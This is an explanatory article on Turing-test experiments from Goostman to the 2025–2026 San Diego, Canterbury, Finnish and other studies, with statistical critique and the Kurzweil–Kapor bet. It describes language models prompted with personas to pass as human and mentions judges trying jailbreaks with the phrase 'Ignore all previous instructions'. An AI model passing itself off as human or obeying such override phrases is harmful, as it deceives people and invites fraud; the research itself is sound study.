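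Goostman may not have become better at conversation between 2012 and 2014. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a post on the organisers' blog, reports that it convinced 29.17% of judges at Bletchley Park in 2012 and a third of the judges in 2014. Veselov said that the team had improved the part of the program that controls the dialogue, but with about 30 judges, a rise of four points is far too small to distinguish from luck. A contest rewards whatever fools its judges with the least effort, and Weintraub and Veselov had both found that it is easier to give a program an excuse for bad answers than to make it give good ones. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the 30 judges, observed in Communications of the ACM that IBM had meanwhile built Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Google had built a self-driving car, though neither machine could pass a Turing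 test.

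## The San Diego experiments of 2025 and 2026

About a decade after Goostman's appearance at the Royal Society, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego ran a much larger three-party test in which every judge had to choose one witness as the human. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, in 73% of its games. The journal PNAS published the study in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with an additional experiment using fifteen-minute games.

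### The design

The same group had already tried a two-party test. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported that after five minutes judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. GPT-4 fell 13 points short of the real people, which is a more useful comparison than how close its 54% is to chance.

Jones and Bergen first ran the three-party test with 126 psychology students at their university, who took part for course credit. They then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

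Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and nobody could send two in a row. The models' replies were delayed according to the length of the messages, so that judges could not identify a model by an instant answer. After five minutes at most, the judge had to pick one witness as the human, rate their own confidence in the choice and give a reason. There was no "unsure" option, and judges did not learn whether they had been right.

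Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games after excluding some data. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with 8 messages in each conversation, so a judge could typically question each witness about four times.

The models played under two sets of instructions. The basic prompt said that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also described the rules and the screen, summarised recent news, and supplied facts that human participants would know, such as the current psychology courses or the payment for taking part. The other version added a persona prompt, which instructed the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

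Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study and kept the best combinations. Picking the best of several entrants inflates the winning score, as it may have done at the Royal Society in 2014. But they tested these combinations again on new participants, so lucky results in the preliminary study could not count towards the 73%.

### Win rates with and without a persona

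The table shows the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human. Llama-3.1-405B is a model from Meta, and GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model that Jones and Bergen included for comparison.

| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
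| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing how the model behaved. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, and in both it was told to pass for human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but are less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like", which people had to do for them.

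Jones and Bergen think a model's reliance on a persona prompt does not weaken the claim that it passed. They argue that every program, including ELIZA, needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a good defence of the claim that the model can imitate a person, but it does less to support claims about the model's own insight, since a model that understood well how people behave in a chat should have been able to work out much of the persona from the basic prompt.

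The persona also resembles the cover stories of earlier contests, since people don't expect long, polished answers from a shy 19-year-old. But it excused far fewer mistakes than Goostman's did, because people would expect a native speaker of that age to know that a camel doesn't have three legs.

GPT-4o played only without a persona, so its 21% should be compared with the 36% GPT-4.5 scored without one, not the 73% it scored with one. In earlier two-party games, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time. Marcus wrote that ChatGPT without the right prompt "gets beaten by ELIZA", but only GPT-4o scored lower than ELIZA, and luck could easily explain the two-point gap over about 130 games each. Still, without a persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though both models can write essays and computer programs.

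The 30% pass mark is so low that ELIZA nearly reached it. Among the online workers, ELIZA won 20 of 73 games, or 27% (95% confidence interval about 18% to 39%), and two more wins would have put it past the mark. GPT-4.5 without a persona exceeded the mark with 36%, even though judges correctly identified the human in almost two-thirds of those games.

### 185 wins in 254 games

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games, or 72.8%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.728 × 0.272 / 254), or about 5.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 67% to 78%. If the judges had been guessing, the model would have won about 127 games, with a standard deviation of 8. Its total is more than seven standard deviations higher, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result.

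The formula assumes that the games are independent, and they nearly were. Each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once, so a gullible judge could not lose to it several times. The same person could be the human witness in more than one game, but with this many participants that should make little difference.

Jones and Bergen describe the model as outperforming the human participants because judges picked the real person in only 69 of the 254 games. This does not mean that the model was cleverer than the person, or even that the person seemed like a machine. A judge who found both witnesses convincing still had to choose one, and a slight preference counted as much as certainty.

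Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from a human, because its win rate was far above 50%. If the judges could not tell the witnesses apart at all, they would have been right about half the time. They were right in only 27% of the games, so reversing every verdict would have given the correct answer in 73%. The judges therefore noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and real people but misread it.

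Jones and Bergen replied that people differ from one another too, so if the same two people competed in many games, one would probably win more often because of personality or writing style. The students and online workers might also have matched the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old, but the researchers did not test that. Turing's criterion, as Copeland reads it, supports them because it sets no upper limit on how often the machine may fool judges. GPT-4.5's result passes by the 50% standard and does not depend on a failure to find a difference.

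### When no difference was found

Llama's result does depend on it. Among the students, Llama with the persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45%. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%. Random guessing would produce a result at least this low about 17% of the time, and researchers usually want that probability (the p-value) to be below 5% before concluding that a difference is real.

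The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had objected to this kind of reasoning in 1995, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. A statistical test can give evidence that two things differ. If it finds no difference, they may be the same, or the experiment may have been too small or careless to reveal how they differ.

A very small experiment illustrates the objection. Suppose a machine with a long-run win rate of only 30% plays ten games. Its result would be significantly below 50% only if it won at most one game, which would happen about 15% of the time, so it would "pass" about 85% of the time. Under this rule, the fewer games the tester runs, the more easily the machine passes. Inattentive judges also make passing easier, because their verdicts are closer to guesses.

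As one of two precautions, Jones and Bergen reversed the standard correction for running several tests at once. The correction makes a difference harder to find, and finding no difference counted as success here, so they halved the p-value instead. This lowered Llama's p-value from 17% to 8%, still above the significance threshold.

The second precaution was to include ELIZA, which would have won about half its games if the judges had been guessing or not paying attention. It won 18% among the students and 27% among the online workers, both significantly below 50%, so the judges could recognise at least some machines.

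But ELIZA is very easy to recognise, so its score shows that the experiment could detect a gap of 23 to 32 points without showing that it could detect a gap of five. The 95% interval for Llama among the students runs from about 36% to 55%. At the lower end, students would be picking the human correctly in 64% of games, well above the 50% expected from guessing. If Llama's true rate were 45%, an experiment of 108 games would find it significantly below 50% only about a quarter of the time. The researchers would have needed roughly 620 games for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

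A better approach is to decide in advance what range of differences would be too small to matter, and then run enough games for the whole confidence interval to fit inside it. With a tolerance of five points either way, Llama's result among the students is far too imprecise, and it doesn't show whether they could tell Llama from a person.

Llama's combined win rate of 56% is an average of two different results. Llama did significantly better than the human witnesses among online workers, winning 65% of its games, but came out slightly behind among students. Luck alone would rarely produce a 19-point gap between groups of this size. The combined figure would have been lower if Jones and Bergen had recruited more students and fewer online workers.

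### The fifteen-minute games

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen responded to the complaint that five minutes is too short by recruiting another 205 people through Prolific, tripling the time limit and preventing judges from stopping early. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages per conversation, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used the newer GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

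GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's confidence interval runs from about 51% to 67%. The researchers described its lead over the human witnesses as marginally significant, and Llama's lead was not significant. Still, judges with 15 minutes and about eleven turns in each chat did no better than guessing against either model, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that the models benefited from time pressure.

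Extra time may have helped the judges. The fairest comparison is with the online workers in the five-minute games, since the longer experiment included no students. Llama's score fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Neither fall is statistically significant, but both are in the direction one would expect if extra time helped. The score of OpenAI's entrant fell further, from 76% to 59%, but the model had also changed, so we can't tell whether extra time contributed.

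In the original experiments, judges who talked for longer in the games against Llama were also more often right. But the judges chose when to stop, so the more careful ones may have taken longer. Within the fifteen-minute experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

Giving the students fifteen minutes would also have been useful. They were better judges than the online workers at five minutes, and the only group against whom Llama failed to reach 50%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because they had more in common with the human witnesses. A student can ask another student about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus, and a model that has only the course list may struggle to answer.

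### How the judges decided

Jones and Bergen also sorted the games by what the judges had tried. A single game could fall into several categories.

| What the judge did | Share of games |
| --- | --- |
| Made small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Asked about the witness's surroundings, such as the weather or the screen | 13% |
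| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Turing's sample questions about arithmetic, chess and poetry would mostly fall into the last category. If judges asked every witness such questions equally often, GPT-4.5 with the persona faced them in only about 30 of its 254 games. The 73% is therefore almost no evidence of whether GPT-4.5 could do a skilled job. Testers have to measure that in other ways, such as by giving models long professional tasks.

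Judges were most often right when they used tactics other than the most popular questions. Some said something strange, such as typing random letters. Others tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, of which "Ignore all previous instructions" is the standard example. Weintraub had recommended typing gibberish against his own program in 1991, when the rules forbade it. Few of the San Diego judges thought of typing gibberish. Jones and Bergen caution that these tactics may not work in themselves, since the judges who used them may have been better at the game anyway.

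A reader who tried the public version of the game described another simple trick in a comment on Jacobine (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a forum post that linked to the preprint. The reader reported asking both witnesses, "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" One said eight and stuck to it when challenged. The other correctly said nine and seemed puzzled that anyone would question it. This was a single game against an unidentified model, and newer models count better, but it shows how much a judge can learn from two well-chosen messages.

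Questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the models. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face because their training data contains so much writing about these experiences. Nobody tried French's more demanding method of comparing ratings.

The judges' reasons follow the same pattern. Judges most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%), such as a typing mistake, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said they relied on a gut feeling. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided a witness was human because it lacked knowledge. One explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

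General knowledge therefore counted against a model, just as Turing foresaw that accurate arithmetic would. A model that answered a question about medieval tax law would probably have looked less human than one that wrote "no idea lol".

Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at identifying them. This is some evidence that the models did not fool only people unfamiliar with AI. But the judges reported their own knowledge and chatbot use in a questionnaire, and someone who uses a chatbot every day has not necessarily practised telling one from a person.

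In another experiment, Jones and his co-authors found that people who read transcripts of earlier games judged about as accurately as the people who had asked the questions. The live judges apparently gained little from asking their own questions, perhaps because few of them pressed a witness on a weak answer.

### The criticisms of Ord and Marcus

According to Marcus, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed to problems in the preprint's details soon after it appeared. Marcus agreed that the result was less impressive than the headlines suggested. He accepted that the new systems were better than those of Goostman's day, but objected that the bar was too low, because fooling people for a few minutes does not mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. He also thought the persona was another trick, and that even a more convincing pass would mainly show how gullible people are.

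The fifteen-minute games only partly address the complaint about length. They show that the models can last longer than five minutes, but fifteen minutes is far short of hours, and the judges were still untrained. Jones and Bergen largely agree about what remains to be done. They suggest games of an hour or more, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Each of these would probably help the judges, so the published win rates are better evidence about how ordinary people with little at stake perform than about how well the best human judges could.

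The San Diego judges fall between Rapaport's credulous and incredulous ones. They knew one witness was a machine and were trying to identify it, but in most games they went about it by making friendly conversation.

The evidence on whether the judges were gullible is mixed. They recognised ELIZA in about three-quarters of its games, and both models with the persona did significantly better than ELIZA in both groups. A tendency to see a mind in any program that talks cannot explain that difference. Jones and Bergen add that a model cannot win a three-party test by superficial means alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it faces about half the time. They think it can still lose for superficial reasons.

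They are probably right that tricks alone are not enough. A model has to follow the conversation, remember what it has said and answer sensibly, which ELIZA could not do. But most judges asked nothing that would separate a competent witness from a very competent one, so once both witnesses gave sensible answers, style could easily decide the game. Marcus is right that GPT-4.5's rise from 36% to 73% came from a change in style, not intelligence, but he is wrong if he means that the result was only a trick.

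Jones also accepts that the test has a philosophical weakness. He told Popular Science, in *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, that one of the main criticisms is its "super behaviorist" view of intelligence, the kind of view that Block used his machine to argue against. The experiment cannot settle that dispute because it records only which witness the judge chose.

Jones and Bergen interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence. In 1950, lack of intelligence was the most obvious thing that would give a machine away, so a test of humanlikeness was also a test of intelligence. Computers have since become so good at arithmetic and chess that skill at them no longer suggests a human. Bergen said in the UC San Diego announcement that the winning traits "aren't the kinds of math and logic problem-solving intelligence" that he thinks Turing had in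 mind.

How humanlike a witness seems depends on each judge's idea of how people and chatbots write. In 2025 many judges expected a chatbot to be polite, well informed and careful with spelling, so a model that was curt, ignorant and sloppy had an advantage over a person who wrote politely. As people learn that models can write this way, slang and typing mistakes will become less convincing, and the same model with the same prompt may win fewer games.

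The experiment directly measures how well a program can pass for a person in a short chat with someone who has no special training. This ability has practical consequences because a fraudster could use such a program to win a stranger's trust. Jones called the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" and concluded that they seem to be very good at it. An employer would need different evidence to judge whether a program could work as an accountant.

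Marcus's preferred alternative would score a machine on whether its answers are correct. In his "comprehension challenge", first proposed in 2014, a machine would watch a new television programme and answer questions about it, such as which characters are lying and why. Testers would have to write new questions constantly and keep the machine away from reviews and analyses published online within hours. Nobody had fully implemented the challenge by 2025, when Marcus estimated that a proper version might cost $25 million to $50 million and was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance.

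## Repeats with other judges, languages and rules

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its San Diego games in English, against American judges, with a persona prompt that researchers wrote. Other researchers have changed the rules, the language, the judges and who the machine has to imitate. In some of these tests almost every judge caught the machine, and in others the judges did no better than guessing.

### Turing's rules at Canterbury

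In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand that followed Turing's 1950 paper as closely as they could. Judges questioned both witnesses for as long as they liked. The researchers also ran the man-woman game so they could score the machine by his criterion.

Each version had 37 valid games. The judge sat alone with two laptops, one for each witness, and after deciding, stuck a note on each laptop marking it as the human or the computer. People from the computer science and philosophy departments could not take part in the machine games, because Turing had wanted judges who were not experts on machines.

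The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than those that passed in San Diego. It fooled one of its 37 judges (3%), while men in the man-woman games fooled 21 of 37 (57%). The upper end of the 95% interval for GPT-4-Turbo's rate is only about 14%, so it failed by any of the usual pass marks.

The men's 57% is much less certain, with an interval from about 41% to 71%. Temtsin and colleagues found that it did not differ significantly from 50% and suggested future testers could save effort by using 50% as the standard. This repeats the mistake Hayes and Ford warned about. With only 37 games, the men's true rate could easily be 60%, and a machine that fooled half its judges would then fail by Turing's criterion.

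Lax rules may not be the only reason GPT-4.5 passed in San Diego, since GPT-5 was still competitive in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, which were about as long as the average machine game at Canterbury. The Canterbury judges used their extra time. Machine games lasted 14 minutes on average and man-woman games 24, and only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes. The Canterbury team found no effect of length on accuracy, but the machine games produced only one wrong verdict, so an effect there would have been hard to detect.

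The model and its prompt probably explain more. GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of its San Diego games. The Canterbury prompt did give GPT-4-Turbo a character, a student with a unisex name, but it also included instructions to use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd combination in a chat. Another instruction was to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself because the surrounding software controls when a reply appears. If the software added no delay, the speed of its replies alone could have exposed the machine.

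Still, a machine with a true win rate of 21% would win at most one of 37 games only about 0.2% of the time. If GPT-4-Turbo converses about as well as GPT-4o, something besides the model's age must have lowered its win rate. That could be the unlimited time, the prompt, the judges' local knowledge or the laboratory setting. To isolate the effect of the rules, a tester would have to give the same model the same prompt under both sets of rules, with judges from the same group.

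### Two minutes and one witness

The largest experiment, an online game called "Human or Not" run by Jannai and colleagues, set a much shorter limit. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or one of several language models with personas, then guessed which it was. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) report in *Who are you?* that players were right in 68% of all games but only 60% of games against a bot.

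Players must therefore have taken people for human more than 68% of the time, compared with 40% for bots, a gap of at least 28 points. Luck can't explain a gap that size with so many players. The bots beat the 30% pass mark, but players took them for human far less often than they did real people, even though players had only two minutes to judge and a short limit makes passing easier.

Because this was a two-party test, the 40% can't be set directly beside GPT-4.5's 73% win rate.

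### Finnish judges and rock climbers

The Canterbury judges had no time limit and caught the machine, but another experiment with no time limit ended differently. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail. Language models learn from far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In an earlier imitation game among people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

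Thirty-six people completed the game. Each judged one pair of witnesses while serving as the human witness for someone else. In each round, the judge typed a question, saw both answers, picked the one they thought was human and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the judges were not significantly better than chance, the same rule by which Llama passed among the San Diego students. That rule is lenient with only 36 verdicts. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35% to 68%. The judges also made a choice after each question, and these 178 choices are more informative. They were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, which narrows the interval to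 about 40% to 57%. The Finnish judges may have done slightly better than guessing, but any advantage was much smaller than the one at Canterbury.

Although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, judges asked only about five questions each, roughly as many as in a five-minute San Diego game. The result therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT 5.2 could pass a test with an hour of close questioning.

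Many judges went wrong by trusting slang. In 23 rounds, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that an answer was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the other as human, though it was vaguer, because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb.

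In imitation games among people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders rarely master a group's way of talking. The Finnish judges relied on the same clue, but the machine had learnt colloquial Finnish without belonging to the group. Judges who looked for personal detail did slightly better than chance. Those who looked for known weaknesses of language models may have done better still, but judges tried this in only 24 rounds.

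Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model convincing. It proposed the persona of a casual Finn aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, dodges some questions and avoids lists. Bergen had said that people had to work out for the models how to appear human. That seems less true of this newer model, although its training text may have included descriptions of earlier personas. The researchers also gave it an advantage by telling it to make each answer about as long as the human witness's, a length an ordinary impostor couldn't know.

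In a test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Arminen published in 2025, the model needed more than fluent slang. According to Segersven and Henttonen, it knew climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Questions about feelings had been little use to the San Diego judges, but a climber can ask about a feeling that climbers know in detail and most people have never had, and is probably better at spotting a second-hand answer. This is closer to French's prediction than anything in the San Diego results.

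### Reading a chat or asking the questions

Judges also do worse when they can't choose the questions. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), judges read finished chats of up to 30 messages on subjects such as films and sports. They recognised 66% of the human speakers as human and 47% of the machines as machines. The average is about 57%, where guessing would score 50% and perfect detection 100%.

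The researchers then ran a live three-party game with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges asked 1, 5, 10 or 20 questions on subjects they chose, and every judge identified the machine. ChatGPT 3.5 had been one of the better imitators in the finished chats, so the change in the test mattered more than any difference between models.

By contrast, Jones and his co-authors had found that people who read San Diego transcripts judged about as well as the people who had asked the questions. The difference may come from the transcripts. Jones's readers saw a judge trying to expose a witness, while Zhang's readers saw two speakers who had no reason to test each other. Readers can benefit from good questions that someone else asked, but friendly chats about films contain few of them.

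In 2026, Nature Human Behaviour published a larger version of the study with 1,916 human judges. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes 72,191 tests on 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI models. Conversation was one of six tasks, which also included writing captions, associating words and naming the main colour in a scene.

In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's success at imitation was only minimally correlated with its scores on standard measures of performance. A caption can be accurate but obviously machine-written, or wrong in a way that a person might be. If the same holds for conversation, ranking models by how often they pass could produce a very different order from ranking them by how well they do useful work.

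### What machine judges notice

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple programs as judges, and the programs told human answers from machine answers much better than people did. The answers therefore contained clues that the human judges missed.

Suppose, for example, that 40% of human answers contain a typing mistake but only 10% of machine answers do. A judge sees one answer, which is equally likely to come from either source. If the judge says "human" when there is a mistake and "machine" when there isn't, they will be right in ½ × (40% + 90%) = 65% of cases. A second judge who ignores typing mistakes and finds no other clue will be right in 50%. The first judge can therefore tell the machine from a person better than chance and the second can't, although both read the same answers.

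In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether judges fail because the text contains no clue to its author or because they don't use the clue. They gave 3,824 people one short story each, about something like irony or deception, with two correct answers to a question about it. One answer came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half the judges had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 then judged the same pairs.

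The researchers measured sensitivity with d′, a standard statistic that separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from a habit of choosing the first or second option. It is z(H) − z(F), where H is how often judges say "first" when that is correct, F is how often they say it when it is wrong, and z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and an H of 70% with an F of 30% gives about 1.05. Only four judges of each kind saw a given pair in a given order under the same instruction, so the usual correction for small samples limits d′ here to about 2.6.

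| Source of the AI answers | Judge | d′ when picking the AI | d′ when picking the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5 much harder to detect than GPT-4, and they did little better than guessing when they had to pick the human. As a judge of the same answers, GPT-5 came close to the highest possible score. GPT-4 had been a poor judge. Its score in one task was negative because it took long answers to be human when they usually came from the AI.

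The clues that GPT-5 used were superficial. The main clue to GPT-4's answers had been that they were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typing mistakes. Human judges still paid attention to length, which no longer helped, and made little use of punctuation. A simple statistical model with 12 features, such as length, typing mistakes and repetition, identified the source correctly in 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, so some of them had apparently learnt the new clues.

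GPT-5 was worse at explaining its choices. Its explanations described detailed, readable answers as signs of an AI, but it was more likely to judge such answers human. A person who relied on those explanations could learn the wrong rule for telling humans from AIs.

These were written answers rather than conversations, and nobody had told the AI to imitate a person. A persona prompt that asks for typos and careless punctuation would remove some of the clues GPT-5 relied on. Inc. Russia reports an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questioned 20 volunteers and the same seven models. Each chatbot could ask up to ten questions. They identified an AI in only 3 of 98 tests, and on average they judged AIs to be human more often than real people.

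The chatbot judges caught three AIs, all of which had only short instructions to act human. They never caught one with a detailed persona, a 21-year-old runner who played jazz trumpet and might make typing mistakes. This persona also shortened the AIs' average reply to 39 words, against 38 for the volunteers. The experiment shows that a language model isn't necessarily a good judge, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would fail at the same task, because the judges were older models and saw one witness at a time.

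### Passing for one particular person

Wellyanto and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pass as the paper's lead author before 20 of his friends and colleagues. This is harder than passing as an unspecified Finnish student, because the model has to resemble one particular person whom the judges know. They gave the model his autobiography, descriptions of his personality and writing style, and relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages. In rounds of up to ten minutes, the judge discussed a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, with two players who both claimed to be the lead author.

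Judges chose the machine over the man's friend, who was imitating him, in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the man himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The interval for the second runs from 18% to 57%, so the machine may have been nearly as convincing as the man or far less so. He also had to play two games at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

The researchers did not tell the judges that one player was a machine, and 14 of the 20 said afterwards that they had not suspected it. The judges were looking for a friend's habits rather than signs of a computer. Some noticed that the machine overdid those habits, using too many emojis or a favourite phrase at the wrong moment. One judge called the machine incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't argue back.

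The rules also helped impostors by barring players from asking personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what someone had given them for their birthday. In all-human games among friends under the same rules, judges identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds. If a machine holds judges to chance in this game, much of its success may come from the ban on the best questions.

In a related experiment, the Individual Turing Test, Wellyanto and colleagues had judges rank possible replies by how likely a particular person was to have written them. Current imitation methods failed when the judges knew that person but did far better when they didn't.

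### A pass belongs to the whole test

The conversational tests differ in too many ways to rank the models by their results.

| Test | Machine | Judges | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 37 people at a university | None | 36 of 37 right |
| Human or Not | Several language models | Over 1.5 million players | 2 minutes | 60% right against bots |
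| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 36 Finnish speakers | None | 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
| Zhang and colleagues, live game | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People choosing their own questions | 1 to 20 questions | All right |
| Paris experiment | Seven chatbots | The same seven chatbots | 10 questions | 3 of 98 caught |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 friends of the person imitated | 10 minutes | 13 of 20 right |

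Comparisons in which the machine stayed the same provide more useful evidence. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate in San Diego. Friends rejected imitations that strangers accepted. GPT-5 found clues in the same answers that left human judges close to guessing. Whether a model passes therefore depends on its prompt, the judges, the human witnesses and the rules, as well as on the model itself.

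Segersven and Henttonen reach a similar conclusion and propose using the test to compare how well machines fit into different social groups. The model still matters. In San Diego, ELIZA did not match a person with any group of judges, and newer models have passed with a wider range of judges than older ones. But the Finnish result also depended on the judges' mistaken belief that chatbots can't write good slang.

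Failures also depend on the test conditions. GPT-4-Turbo's failure at Canterbury doesn't show that it would fail with a better prompt, or with judges who knew less about the university it claimed to attend. But if one judge can reliably tell a machine from people under fair conditions, the two are distinguishable under those conditions, no matter how many other judges were fooled. To support a claim that no difference exists, testers would therefore need to use the best judges available, including machines, and let them ask their own questions.

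## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on a two-hour test

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their rules require two-hour interviews, eight times as long as the longest San Diego games. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The wager was the first on Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. According to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, it was the largest there until the investor Warren Buffett bet on index funds.

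### The rules

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A trial has three judges, one computer and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews all four by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. A full session has at least three trials. The witnesses and the computer may invent life stories.

A committee of three picks the judges and witnesses and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and the third member is meant to hold a "middle ground" position. Kurzweil, a committee member or the Foundation can call a session before the last one in 2029, but Kurzweil and committee members must find the money for any session they call. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029.

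The rules define a human as someone without machine-enhanced intelligence, and they count using an external computer as enhancement. Read literally, this bars judges from consulting a language model. That may help the machine being tested, since GPT-5 noticed clues in written answers that human judges missed.

To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
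- Its median humanness rank is at least as high as those of two or more of the three human witnesses. Each judge ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

Here is an example of a pass. Judges 1 and 2 call the computer human, and judge 3 calls it a machine.

| Witness | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Human A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
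| Human B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Human C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The computer's median of 3 is better than those of humans B and C, so it passes even though judge 3 ranked it last. The ranking prevents a computer from passing only because the judges are generous. If all three called every witness human, the computer would meet the first condition, but it would still fail if they all ranked it the least human of the four.

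Three judges are very few, and the rules don't specify how many trials the computer must win in a session. Suppose it fools each judge one time in three, and the judges decide independently. Its chance of fooling at least two of them in a trial is 3 × (⅓)² × ⅔ + (⅓)³ = 7/27, or 26%. In a session of three trials, its chance of success is 59% if it needs to win only one, 17% if it needs two, and 2% if it needs all three. The ranking condition could only lower these figures. The committee would have to set the required number of wins before a session, because that choice could easily decide who wins the bet.

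### What Kapor and Kurzweil expected

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer can't have human experiences because it has no body, senses, feelings or awareness. He expected it to fail when "a smart judge bent on exposing it" asked about such experiences. He also doubted that it could learn about them second-hand. Kurzweil wanted machines to acquire knowledge from scanned books, but Kapor thought that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words. On this view, a machine that had read a whole library would be an idiot savant. He conceded that it might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on recalling facts.

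Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that machines would also have real or virtual bodies, and would learn by dealing with people and watching them interact online. He expected engineers to work out how the brain handles emotion and to build machines on the same principles.

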